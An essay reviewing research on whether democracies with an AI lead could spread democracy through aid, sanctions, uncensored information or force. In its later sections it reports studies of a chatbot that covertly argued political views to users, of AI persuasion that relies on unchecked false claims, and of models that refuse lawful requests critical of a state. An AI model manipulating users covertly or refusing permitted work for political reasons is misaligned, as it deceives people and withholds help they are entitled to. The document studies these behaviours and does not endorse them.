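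Linkage is hard to separate from geography. All six eastern European countries in the sample eventually had some prospect of joining the EU, so the effect of dense ties there may partly be due to the membership offer. Rulers can also choose their ties, and can expel foreign universities and investors if they see them building support for democracy. *External Influence and Democratization* (2014), which compares Ukraine with Belarus, criticizes Levitsky and Way for overlooking how domestic elites strengthen links with some foreign powers and cut links with others.

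Amodei wants to isolate adversaries until they accept the coalition's terms, but these findings suggest that trade, travel and study abroad made pressure effective, and isolation removes them. For example, a Chinese company that can no longer buy American chips has one less reason to care what Americans think of its government.

By 2019, 15 of the 35 regimes had become democracies and stayed that way. Another six had democratized and then relapsed, four had become full autocracies, and ten had never left the middle category. So 21, or 60 percent, became democracies at least once in about three decades. That is impressive, but these cases were relatively easy because they had legal opposition parties and contested elections from the start, and the West had no serious rival for half of the period.

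### Aid and the need for allies

Aid can encourage democracy if donors threaten to withdraw it, or if they spend it on things like election monitoring and independent courts. It can also keep a dictator in power by paying his soldiers. Which effect prevails seems to depend on what else donors want.

*Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (Dunning 2004) re-examined data on sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 1997. An earlier study had found that aid made recipients slightly more democratic, and Dunning showed that this effect appeared only as the Cold War was ending and afterwards. While the United States and the Soviet Union competed for African allies, a ruler could ignore a donor's demand for elections because the donor was unlikely to risk losing him to the other side. As that competition ended, donors could credibly threaten to withhold aid. In November 1991 they suspended new aid to Kenya, and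 within days President Moi agreed to legalize opposition parties. He won the next two elections, which were tilted in his favor, and stayed in office until 2002.

*Aid Is Not Oil* (2015) reports a similar shift in a wider sample, covering 1973 to 2010. On average, aid made democratic change in autocracies less likely during the Cold War but not afterwards. Autocracies of particular strategic importance could still use aid to resist change after the Cold War.

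The AI contest resembles the Cold War more than the 1990s because China can offer other governments AI models, loans and weapons. As long as it can, the coalition will want friendly governments near chip factories, mines and shipping lanes, whether or not they hold elections. Pax Silica has already admitted Qatar and the United Arab Emirates on that basis. The coalition's demands for democracy may not be believable until it has won the contest, even though those demands are supposed to help it win.

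Most studies of aid have a problem because donors give more to countries that are already improving. If aid and democracy rise together, the democracy may have attracted the aid. *Foreign aid, human rights and democracy promotion* (Carnegie and Marinov, 2017) avoids this problem by using the presidency of the Council of the EU, which governments hold in turn for six months, in an order fixed years ahead. The government that holds it from July to December has some control over the aid budget and tends to favour its country's former colonies. A former French colony may therefore get extra money because it is France's turn, whatever is happening in the former colony's politics.

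The design yields 2,505 yearly observations of aid recipients between 1987 and 2006. Former colonies of the presiding country received about 16 percent more EU aid in the following year. Presidencies in the first half of the year, which lack that influence over the budget, brought no increase, which is consistent with the explanation. The extra aid improved human rights and democracy scores over the next few years. But Devpolicy's *Aid, democracy and rights* (2013), which discusses the working paper behind the article, notes that the gains faded once the extra money stopped.

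A preliminary re-analysis makes the effect on democracy look doubtful. Iannantuoni (2021), in *Strategy and Volatility in Foreign Aid Allocation*, confirmed the average increase in aid, but the estimated change was negative for about 45 percent of the 109 former colonies. She again found an improvement on one index of human rights, but none on another and no significant change in democracy. Carnegie and Marinov's method is sound enough to make some effect on rights believable. But we can't learn much from it about the effect of offering cures and rapid growth, because that offer would be vastly larger than a 16 percent rise in one donor's aid.

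Money spent directly on democracy has a somewhat better record. Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and Seligson (2007), in *The Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building*, separated American democracy programmes from other aid in 165 countries between 1990 and 2003. They estimated that an extra $10 million in a year would increase an average country's expected democratic progress that year about fivefold. The expected progress was so small that even five times as much would rarely turn an autocracy into a democracy, but it was a good return for the price. One reason may be that such programmes pay for things a ruler can't easily divert. *Did aid promote democracy* (2015) similarly argues that technical assistance in Africa, which donors watched closely, left rulers with less money for buying support, so they had to concede political rights to their opponents.

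The United States has since dismantled much of this assistance. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of the programmes of USAID, the American aid agency, and closed it. Tan, Amarasinghe and Ubilava (2026), who study how the suspension affected conflict in Africa, attribute it entirely to American domestic politics. Governments lost their money whether or not they had met the conditions attached to it. The abruptness may also have done harm. *Costly Signals?*, which covers American democracy aid from 1982 to 2013, links sudden shocks in that aid to later repression. A ruler offered American AI in exchange for holding elections would have good reason to ask whether the next president would honour the offer.

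### Sanctions

*Coercive or Corrosive* (Peksen and Drury 2010) compared countries under economic sanctions with others between 1972 and 2000 and found that sanctions made their targets less democratic, both immediately and over the longer term. Comprehensive sanctions did more damage than limited ones. Peksen and Drury argue that a government under sanctions can direct scarce goods to its supporters and treat critics as allies of a foreign enemy. In Iraq during the 1990s, for example, most families came to depend on food rations from Saddam Hussein's government.

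Von Soest and Wahman (2015), in *Are Democratic Sanctions Really Counterproductive?*, replied that the average effect combines sanctions imposed over elections with those imposed over nuclear weapons, terrorism, drugs and border disputes. Using a new dataset of sanctions against autocracies from 1990 to 2010, sorted by stated purpose, they found that sanctions as a whole did not raise the level of democracy. Sanctions that explicitly demanded democracy, however, were associated with gains in democracy, mainly because the targeted leaders and regimes were more likely to fall.

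The two findings are compatible. A ruler under sanctions for building missiles can't end them by holding an election, but he can still use them as an excuse to crack down. The more hopeful finding may somewhat overstate the effect of democratic sanctions, however, because Western governments often impose them after coups, when the new rulers are insecure and might have fallen anyway.

Current chip controls belong with the sanctions that don't promote democracy. The United States justifies them by citing the military uses of AI, and it has not said that China could have the chips if it held free elections. The controls may still be worthwhile for keeping the lead in AI, but this evidence gives no reason to expect them to loosen the Communist Party's hold on power.

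### Neighbours and waves

Democracy also spreads without outside offers or threats. Gleditsch and Ward (2006) found in *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization* that since 1815 a country with mostly democratic neighbours has had about a 75 percent chance of being a democracy itself, compared with about 14 percent for a country with mostly undemocratic neighbours. Neighbours share much else, including wealth, religion and former rulers, so this gap exaggerates the influence of example. But Gleditsch and Ward also found that an autocracy was more likely to become a democracy when more of its neighbours were democracies or had recently made the same change.

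If that is right, a coalition's early successes would make later ones easier, because each new democracy gives nearby autocracies another democratic neighbour. The evidence on the strength of this effect is mixed. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz studied 36 countries and found that those with more democratic neighbours were more democratic, but the link disappeared when they looked only at changes within each country. Revolts may also spread across borders without producing democracy. Protests spread from Tunisia to much of the Arab world in 2011, but only Tunisia became a democracy, and it remained one for about a decade.

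Transitions come in waves that include countries far apart, so the influence of neighbours can't fully explain them. Seva Gunitsky, in *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), traces the waves of the twentieth century to abrupt changes in the power of leading states. A country that suddenly becomes dominant can impose its system on others, win them over with trade and protection, or attract imitators because its success suggests that the system works. Gunitsky found that these shifts predicted waves of regime change even after he accounted for domestic conditions and the influence of neighbours.

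This mechanism does not favour democracy as such. The Allied victory in 1918 produced a wave of new democracies in Europe, but the Depression and Germany's recovery produced a fascist wave, and Soviet power after 1945 spread communism across half the continent. If China took the lead in AI, Gunitsky's theory would predict a wave away from democracy.

The waves also recede, at least in part. While a new great power is at its height, governments adopt its institutions even where local conditions don't suit them, and some of those institutions collapse once the pressure eases. By 1939 dictators ruled most of the countries in central and eastern Europe that had become democracies after the First World War.

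The wave of democratization that followed the Soviet collapse in 1991 is the closest precedent for an AI lead. According to Levitsky and Way, the United States and Europe had no equal in military, economic or ideological power for about fifteen years. Multiparty elections spread to countries such as Benin, Mali, Haiti and Albania, which should have remained dictatorships by almost every theory of democratization. Many of these countries held elections but did not become democracies. Levitsky and Way count 33 competitive authoritarian regimes in 1995, more than the number of full democracies in the developing and post-communist world. *Democratization During the Third Wave*, Haggard and Kaufman's review of the transitions since the 1970s, adds that the rising total of democracies hid a steady stream of countries moving away from democracy.

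Western pressure for democracy weakened in the 2000s. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq and the financial crisis of 2008 left Western governments with less money and prestige, and autocrats found other patrons. Western pressure had forced Hun Sen of Cambodia to allow competitive elections in the 1990s. With Chinese support, he later banned the main opposition party and jailed or exiled its leaders. Daniel Ortega's government in Nicaragua received an estimated $4.5 billion in aid from Venezuela as it dismantled the country's democracy.

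Even so, only five of the original 35 regimes were full autocracies in 2019, fewer than one might expect after the pressure had eased. Levitsky and Way give two main reasons: most people still regard elections as the proper way to choose a government, and many autocrats are too weak to abolish them. In 2010, for example, a few thousand lightly armed protesters overwhelmed the police in Kyrgyzstan's capital and drove out the president. The second reason is less reassuring now, because AI surveillance could give poor, badly organized governments a capacity for repression they have never had.

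An AI lead would come about differently from the Western lead of 1991. The Soviet Union collapsed under its own system, which discredited that system even among people who had believed in it. China could fall behind in AI and still grow quickly, and its government could blame American chip controls for the gap. Foreign observers might then attribute the democracies' lead to better chips rather than to elections.

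### Why China lies outside most of the evidence

If every state except China became a democracy, a world of 200 states would have only 199 pairs made up of a democracy and a non-democracy, or 1 percent of all pairs. But one of them would be China and the United States. China matters most to the argument, and the evidence that outside incentives and example produce democracies is weakest there.

China was never a candidate for the EU and was not among Schimmelfennig and Scholtz's 36 countries. Levitsky and Way left it out of their 35 because it has no national elections in which an opposition could compete. Carnegie and Marinov's method relies on former European colonies that receive EU aid. Broader studies of sanctions and neighbours may include China, but only as one country among many, so their average results could be correct without applying to China. New democracies also usually have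 democratic neighbours, but only a handful of China's fourteen land neighbours hold free elections.

China also has the features that protected governments from outside pressure after 1991. Levitsky and Way write that outright dictatorship became too hard to sustain for all but a few states, usually ones with nuclear weapons, oil or a vast domestic market. China has nuclear weapons and a vast domestic market, and its ruling party is far better organized than most of those that fell.

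The United States once tried to make China's trade access depend on human rights. In May 1993, four years after the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, President Bill Clinton extended China's normal access to the American market for a year and said he would renew it in 1994 only if China made progress on human rights. He didn't ask for elections. China made few concessions, American companies lobbied to protect their sales, and in May 1994 Clinton renewed the access anyway and dropped the human rights condition. China's economy was then less than a tenth the size of America's at market exchange rates. It is now well over half the size, and American companies have far more to lose.

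The best historical reason for hope is the Soviet Union, which, like China, was a huge nuclear power ruled by a communist party. Mikhail Gorbachev allowed contested elections in 1989 without an invasion or an offer of membership in any international organization. He pursued reform partly because the Soviet economy was falling behind the West, including in computing, so a large technological lead may push a rival's leaders toward change. But within three years Gorbachev had lost office and the Soviet Union had dissolved, and Russia later returned to autocracy. Chinese leaders have studied that collapse closely, and Xi Jinping has told party officials that the Soviet party fell because its members stopped believing in it and nobody was "man enough" to resist.

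## Whether uncensored information and AI services weaken autocracies

If Xi is right that the Soviet party fell because its members stopped believing in it, information might weaken an autocracy that doesn't yield to offers or threats. This is the second route to democracy in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei hopes that democracies can use their AI lead to provide news and AI services that autocracies can't technically block or monitor. He argues that repressive governments survive by denying people "a certain kind of common knowledge". Many citizens may despise the ruler, but none can be sure how many others do. He imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and has written about how to rally support against a dictator.

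An uncensored service can lead to democracy only if people can reach it, use it for politics, change their minds about the government, and act together against it. The government then has to fall or give way. Researchers have tested the early steps with large samples and careful designs but know much less about the later ones.

### Access and use

In 2015, the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, blocked 9 of the world's 20 most popular news sites, but people in Beijing could get around it with any of more than a dozen tools, the most expensive of which cost $25 a month. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when more people have such a tool. They gave some university students in Beijing free access to one for 18 months, while others stayed on the censored internet. The sample was 1,800 students according to Chen and Yang's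 2018 draft, but about 1,400 according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

Free access alone had very little effect. Nearly half of the students never used the tool, and fewer than 5 percent of those who received no further encouragement used it to read foreign news.

Other students also got four months of encouragement, first newsletters about foreign websites and then news quizzes with small cash rewards. Their reading of the *New York Times* Chinese site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, a respectable amount given that American subscribers spend about 12.9 minutes a week on the newspaper's site. They kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped, and when the free access ended, about 23 percent of the newly exposed students paid to keep it. Chen and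 Yang conclude that students had underestimated the value of uncensored news. Fear of the government is unlikely to explain why they had read so little of it before, because a few newsletters and quizzes would not have removed that fear.

An unblockable AI service would give people access to uncensored information without giving them a reason to ask about politics. It might still teach them somewhat more about politics than access to a blocked newspaper would, because people use AI for many other things. A student who wanted help with an essay on modern China could learn about the Tiananmen killings without looking for them.

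### What information does to support for a government

The encouraged students did change their minds. By the end of the experiment, newly exposed students reported 21.3 percent less trust in the Chinese government than students without exposure. They were also more pessimistic about the economy and more willing to act for political change. But they were 64 percent more likely to plan on attending graduate school abroad, so some of the people most affected by the news may have left China. Across all the measures, access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile of the original distribution to the 55th, a real but modest shift.

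A far larger study, *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2020), covers the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks that let people easily browse the web and watch videos on their phones. It combines maps of 3G coverage with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017, and compares regions of the same country that got 3G at different times. In an average region, 39 percent of the population gained coverage over the decade, which lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent.

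Regions that get 3G early might differ in other ways, so Guriev and colleagues also used lightning frequency to estimate 3G's effect. Lightning damages mobile equipment, which makes operators expand more slowly where it strikes often, regardless of what people there think of the government. They again found that 3G lowered approval. Older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but very little web content, did not lower approval.

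3G had no such effect in countries that censored the internet, even though more people there went online too. Among countries with a free internet, the effect was strongest where the government controlled newspapers and television. This supports Amodei's claim that free information undermines autocracy only if autocrats can't censor it. It also seems to conflict with the Beijing experiment, in which most students who could get around censorship didn't. One likely reason for the difference is that people on an uncensored network come across criticism of the government on sites they and their friends already use, while the Beijing students had to look for it elsewhere. People would probably have to seek out a foreign AI service too.

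Uncensored information doesn't favour democracy in particular. In eight of the least corrupt countries, including Denmark and Japan, 3G mobile internet raised approval of the government. But across 33 European democracies, it reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region, and only populist parties gained. A new democracy with a free internet could therefore face the same loss of confidence that weakened the old regime.

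In East Germany, foreign media appear to have made an autocracy more popular. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but hills and distance kept the signal out of most of the Dresden district. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) compared otherwise similar people with and without reception. Their data came from a formerly secret survey of 3,564 East Germans, mostly teenagers and young adults, conducted between November 1988 and February 1989. About 64 percent of respondents in Dresden never watched West German television, compared with 2 percent elsewhere. Kern and Hainmueller estimated that watching it raised support for the regime by 11 to 15 percent.

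They think the main reason was entertainment. West German programmes made dull evenings more bearable, and viewers were considerably more satisfied with their leisure. Applications to emigrate show the same pattern, and they are less likely than survey answers to be insincere because applicants risked losing their jobs. Within the Dresden district, counties with no West German television had more than twice the application rate of counties with at least partial reception.

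This result is a problem for the coalition because an AI service would entertain people, keep them company and help with their work, as well as inform them. Amodei expects better mental health and well-being to increase support for democracy, but they might also make it easier to live under an autocracy.

### From private opinion to protest

A person who has turned against the government still has to decide whether to join a protest, and that decision depends on what others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this in 1978 with a hypothetical crowd of 100 people. One person will protest alone, another will join once one person is protesting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and eventually all 100 take part. If the person who needed one companion needs two instead, the first person protests alone, although average opinion in the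 crowd has barely changed.

If real protests work at all like this, we can't tell from the average changes of opinion in these studies whether a revolt would follow. In East Germany, for example, about two-thirds of the survey's respondents agreed in the winter of 1988–89 that those in power governed in ways consistent with their own views. Within a year, mass protests had forced the government to open the Berlin Wall. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) reports that Kern later examined and rejected the common claim that West German television spread news of those protests.

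Better communication has helped protesters elsewhere. Guriev and colleagues describe research showing that 2G phones made protests more likely across Africa during economic downturns between 1998 and 2012. The phones carried little political news, but they let an already discontented minority coordinate. This is some of the best support for an AI Popović, which would also help people who already wanted to act. In Russia, the spread of the social network VK increased both protests and support for the government, so it may have helped organizers while moving the majority away from them.

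An AI adviser that talks to each user privately would also not create the common knowledge Amodei wants. A million people might each learn how to organize without knowing about one another. The service could solve this by telling users how many people in their city had promised to turn out, but it would then hold a list of those people that the secret police would want.

Evidence for the last step, from protest to a change of government, mostly comes from individual cases. Guriev and colleagues cite a study finding that high-speed internet in Malaysia helped end the ruling coalition's 40-year monopoly on power. Malaysians could act on what they learned at the next election, as Slovak voters did against Mečiar, but Chinese citizens can't vote their government out. In East Germany, the Soviet Union declined to use its troops to save the government, but the Chinese Communist Party doesn't rely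 on a foreign army to stay in power.

### AI censorship and surveillance

Governments can use AI against each of these links. *AI-tocracy*, a study of facial recognition in China, provides the most direct evidence on protest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched local unrest with government purchasing. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, their data covered 9,267 incidents from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million contracts. They found that governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

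After winning the contracts, the companies developed more new products for both commercial customers and the government. Beraja and colleagues therefore think repression and innovation could sustain each other. The study covers mostly local unrest and an older, narrower kind of AI, so it can't show that surveillance would stop a national uprising. But it shows that AI repression has already worked on a large scale, which nobody has yet shown for AI-assisted liberation.

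Newer systems could do much more. Amodei himself warns that a powerful AI might read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with a government, even those who never say so openly. A dissident's encrypted conversation with a foreign AI gives little protection if the police can break into the phone. Such surveillance would also mean that the coalition has to offer more in its bargain.

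Chinese AI models also censor what they help people write. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models complied with requests based on harmless political claims and on claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of the harmless requests and 18 percent of those critical of China. Moonshot blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before they reached its Kimi K3 model. Someone who downloaded the model could avoid that filter, but not any refusals Moonshot had trained into the model itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests critical of China (83 percent) than with harmless ones (70 percent), so access to an American model would make a difference to a Chinese user.

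According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Chinese models refuse requests for help with collective action much more often than requests to express a political position, even when the proposed activity is lawful, peaceful and supportive of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media, which Chen and Yang cite, found that human censors also prioritized removing posts about collective action. Both findings suggest that the Chinese authorities share Amodei's view of what keeps them in power.

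### What the persuasion experiments measure

A coalition might try to speed up change by having its AI argue for democracy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI is very good at open argument. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, some of them world champions. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

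When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a coalition persuaded one in ten adults in a country to have a single such conversation, and the effect decayed at the same rate, average opinion would differ by about 0.2 points after five to ten months.

Getting people into the conversation is also difficult. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some voters, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.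 A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

Users rarely encountered the hidden campaign's argument. Even after Velez and colleagues added news stories and suggested topics to encourage talk about the economy, 40 percent of targeted users never saw it. Those who saw it more often were no more persuaded. They saw brief remarks, whereas the open conversation was a sustained argument. Users in the covert group also found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to keep using it. In an autocracy, where the government would be eager to expose a foreign plot, that suspicion could ruin the service for people who only wanted the news.

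Neither experiment shows that AI could bring down a government. The participants lived in democracies, risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and gave up at most a pound. A protester in an autocracy may lose a job or go to prison, and can't succeed unless many others protest too. The experiments also didn't involve a hostile government that could block the chatbot, arrest its users or respond with its own AI.

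They don't show that AI persuasion will stay weak, either. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their chatbot restrained, and eight weeks is short compared with the years of personal contact that Amodei fears could let an AI "essentially" brainwash people. But an autocracy could arrange years of contact more easily than a foreign coalition could, because it can put its own AI into schools, workplaces and phones.

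### Foreign persuasion and self-government

Amodei thinks democracies probably don't need to deliver propaganda, only to defend against attacks and "unblock the free flow of information". Unblocking information is easy to reconcile with self-government because, as a form of outside pressure, it is similar to open support. A government that blocks the news also has a weak claim to be defending its people's right to decide.

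The Beijing experiment complicates this position, because unblocking alone had almost no effect. Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look". Doing that is still far from propaganda. The students knew they were getting newsletters and rewards, and they could read an article and disagree with it. A coalition that openly did the same would influence what people paid attention to, as a teacher or newspaper editor does, but let them draw their own conclusions.

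AI persuasion is harder to defend, even when it is open. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims an AI made predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and that participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. An unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, far more than anyone could check in 14 minutes. People persuaded this way would have exercised more judgment than the Algerians in Walzer's example, who become social democrats by drinking the water, but perhaps not enough for the change to count as their own decision.

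One reply is that people in an autocracy aren't deciding freely because their government already manipulates them, so a foreign campaign might only offset that manipulation. This justifies giving people the facts and arguments that their government hides, but it doesn't justify deceiving them further. A covert campaign would also be hard to reconcile with Amodei's own principles. The ban he proposes for democracies covers only propaganda aimed at their own citizens, but he also argues that mass propaganda with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity.

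The AI Popović raises a different problem, because its users would ask for its help. A dissident who asks how to organize a strike is exercising political freedom, and a foreign adviser can answer without making the decision for them. But if one company's model advised every opposition group in a country, its training would influence which tactics they chose, which allies they sought and perhaps what constitution they demanded. The coalition could reduce this influence by publishing the model's instructions and offering competing models. Outsiders could also test the models for hidden political aims, as Velez and colleagues recommend, since covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes. These safeguards would be much harder to maintain if the service belonged to the intelligence agencies that Amodei wants to help disrupt autocracies from within.

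## How often democracy has been imposed by force

If neither bargains nor uncensored information ended an autocracy, the coalition could still use force. People who think force can create democracy usually cite West Germany and Japan. The Allies occupied both countries after defeating them in the Second World War, and within about ten years both were democracies allied with the United States.

### West Germany, Japan and two other occupations

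The Allies replaced institutions as well as leaders. American officials in Tokyo drafted a constitution in about a week in February 1946, and the Japanese parliament adopted it with changes later that year. Japanese women first voted in a national election in April 1946. The occupation lasted until 1952. In Germany, the western Allies began with local elections in 1946. German delegates then wrote a constitution within limits set by the Allies, and West Germans elected their first national parliament under it in 1949. The Allies kept some powers over West Germany until 1955.

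Both countries were also unusually promising. Downes and Monten point out in *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* that they were already industrialized and had little ethnic or linguistic diversity. A 2020 research review from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that generally opposes military intervention, adds that both had capable bureaucracies and that Germany had been a democracy before. Japan had some democratic experience too. It had elected a parliament since 1890, and party leaders headed most of its governments in the 1920s.

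Total defeat helped, because it discredited the old rulers and left them without an army to resist with. The Soviet Union then became a common enemy of the occupiers and the occupied. The political scientist David Edelstein, whose work the Cato review cites, argues that people tolerate an occupier when they fear another country more, and that the same fear gives the occupier a reason to stay.

James Dobbins and his colleagues at RAND think such local advantages matter less than the occupier's effort, "measured in time, manpower, and money". Two other occupations that began in 1945 help distinguish between these explanations.

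| Occupied country | Industrialized by 1945 | Earlier competitive elections | Occupier | Government afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Yes | Yes | United States, Britain, France | Democracy from 1949 |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Mainly the United States | Democracy from 1952 |
| East Germany | Yes | Yes | Soviet Union | Communist dictatorship until 1989–90 |
| South Korea | No | No | United States | Mostly autocratic until 1987 |

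East Germany had the same history as West Germany and suffered the same defeat, but its occupier wanted a communist state. Favourable conditions were not enough without an occupier who wanted democracy. In South Korea, the United States governed for three years, fought a war to protect the country, kept troops there and gave it a great deal of aid. South Koreans also had a dangerous common enemy in the north. But the country was poor and had just spent 35 years as a Japanese colony, and it became a lasting democracy only after it had industrialized. Four cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that effort and a shared enemy can fail when a country isn't ready for democracy.

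### Seventy cases compared with similar states

Downes and Monten's main article, *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), examines seventy foreign-imposed regime changes in the twentieth century. They count cases in which one government forced out the effective leader of another state and that state stayed formally independent, which excludes annexations and failed attempts. The seventy include coups that a foreign government brought about, and many cases in which nobody was trying to create a democracy.

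Because interveners don't pick countries at random, Downes and Monten matched the targets with countries that had similar domestic conditions but no imposed regime change. If interveners mostly invade poor and divided countries, for example, democracy might have failed there anyway. Suppose a target gains three points on a 21-point scale of democracy in the decade after an invasion. If similar countries that nobody invaded also gained three points, perhaps because democracy was spreading everywhere, the estimated effect of the invasion is zero.

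On average, the targets gained little compared with similar states, and they were no more likely to become consolidated democracies. Democratic interveners did no better than autocratic ones, and the United States did no better than other democracies. The Cato Institute reports that only three of the 28 American cases Downes and Monten identified produced a lasting democracy.

Results varied around this average. Interveners who removed a leader but left the rest of the political system in place had the worst results. The Shah of Iran gained power through an American-backed coup in 1953, as did Augusto Pinochet in Chile in 1973, and neither wanted to risk losing it in a free election. Interveners did better when they built new institutions, for instance by sponsoring elections, in countries that were wealthy, fairly homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. They also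 did well when they restored a democracy that an enemy had interrupted, as the Allies did in France, Belgium and the Netherlands. These restorations count as successes in the data, although the countries already had experience with democratic elections.

The effect of the intervener's own efforts is less certain. Peceny (2014) explains in *Article Review 26* that attempts to change institutions are strongly linked to democracy across all 6,618 observations in the data, but many of those observations come from countries that had little in common with the targets. In the matched comparison, the link is significant only at the 10 percent level. If the attempts made no difference, chance alone would produce a link at least this strong up to one time in ten, and most political scientists ask for one in twenty. Downes and Monten conclude that sponsoring elections is not enough without favourable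 conditions. That seems fair, though one would also expect a weak result in a few dozen cases if the efforts had a modest real effect.

Matching corrects only for differences that researchers have measured, and it's hard to think of any country that resembled Germany in 1945 except the Soviet-occupied part of Germany.

Downes and Monten call these findings a paradox because weak and poor states are the easiest to overthrow but the least likely to become democracies afterwards.

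### Which cases count as attempts at democracy

In *Correspondence* (2013), the political scientist William Nomikos challenged how Downes and Monten had sorted their cases. Nomikos reclassified some of them as "foreign-imposed democratization" and estimated that category's effect separately. Downes and Monten replied in the same exchange. Their original article had already separated interveners who promoted democratic institutions from those who only changed the leader, so the disagreement is partly about where to draw that line.

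The line between serious and token attempts matters because there are so few successes. Suppose that five of twenty attempts to build democracy succeeded. If a researcher decides that four of the failures were never serious attempts, the success rate rises from 25 percent to 31 percent. Some reclassification may be justified, because an occupier can hold an election with no intention of letting anyone but its preferred candidate win. But a researcher who knows how each case ended may be quicker to doubt that the failed attempts were sincere.

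Peceny objects that the list of cases is too short. It leaves out foreign interventions that ended civil wars, such as the one that led to the Dayton agreement in Bosnia, although several countries became consolidated democracies after United Nations peacekeeping missions. It also leaves out American pressure on friendly autocrats, as in El Salvador in the 1980s, because the United States did not depose the leader. In Nicaragua, American-backed rebels helped push President Daniel Ortega into the 1990 election, which he lost. Peceny admits that a longer list would also contain more failures, such as the American-backed rebels who lost in Angola, and that the successes and failures might still cancel out.

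Peceny had a stake in the question, having argued earlier that American interventions which specifically promoted free elections often left behind resilient democracies. Pearson, Walker and Stern (2006), in *Military Intervention and Prospects for Democratization*, re-examined the countries he regarded as successes and supported only part of his thesis. *Should we really force them to be free* (2007) found no particular long-term benefit from interventions that tried to force free elections. Peceny's complaint about the missing cases is still reasonable, but it gives limited help to an advocate of force, because in several of his best examples the intervener ended a war or pressured an ally rather than overthrowing a government.

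### Why democratic leaders may prefer a compliant autocrat

In *Intervention and Democracy* (2006), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs trace the failures to politics in the intervening country. They argue that, to stay in office, a president who sends troops abroad has to show voters some result, such as an ally against terrorism or a secure supply of oil. A freely elected government in the target country might refuse to provide it, because its own voters want something else. An autocrat who depends on foreign support is more likely to do as the president asks.

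An essay on this research for the Hoover Institution lists three ways an intervener can get a compliant government. It can support a friendly autocrat, appoint an acting government that will hold elections "when conditions permit", or design electoral rules that favour its preferred side. The intervener's own voters are usually glad that the war is over and don't look closely at the new government.

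The essay counts more than 35 American interventions in developing countries since the Second World War and finds that only one, in Colombia, was followed by a full and stable democracy within ten years. That is a lower success rate than Downes and Monten's three in 28, but the two counts cover different kinds of cases. The essay leaves out Germany and Japan, and it includes flyovers and advisory missions, which were unlikely to change a country's system of government. Colombia is also a questionable success, because it already held competitive elections and the United States had gone there to fight the drug trade.

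The essay also disputes the importance of local conditions. Countries next to the targets generally made more progress toward democracy, which, according to the essay, suggests that the region's poverty was not to blame. But comparing neighbours is cruder than comparing matched states, since an intervener may choose the most troubled country in a region. Peceny adds that Downes and Monten's cases include several democracies that did try to build democratic institutions, which Bueno de Mesquita and Downs would not expect. Interveners' motives probably explain many of the cases in which nobody tried to build such institutions, while local conditions probably explain many of the failed attempts.

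*Democratic Jihad?* (Gleditsch, Christiansen and Hegre, 2007) gives a somewhat more favorable account of military interventions between 1960 and 1996. Interventions by democracies seemed to promote democratization in the short term, but the targets tended to end up among the "unstable semi-democracies". The study counts a change from a military junta to flawed elections as progress, even though the country falls short of full democracy. The stricter standard of full democracy is the relevant one for the AI argument, because the democratic peace may not extend to semi-democracies.

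### Civil war and relations with the intervener

More than 40 percent of states that go through foreign-imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years, according to *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an essay by Downes excerpted by Bunk. Some of these states might have had one anyway, since countries on the edge of civil war also attract intervention. But Downes's later book, *Catastrophic Success*, draws on two centuries of cases and concludes that regime change itself makes civil war more likely.

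The essay describes three ways this happens. The fighting may be part of removing the old regime, as in Hungary in 1919, when the ruler who replaced a communist government had about 5,000 suspected communists and sympathizers killed. The losers may fight to regain their position, as in Cambodia, where Vietnam's army quickly defeated the Khmer Rouge but the survivors escaped to the jungle and fought for another decade. Or the new rulers may provoke a rebellion through their policies. In Guatemala, American-supported leaders took back land that the deposed government had given to peasants, and in 1960 a civil war began that lasted more than thirty years and killed about 200,000 people.

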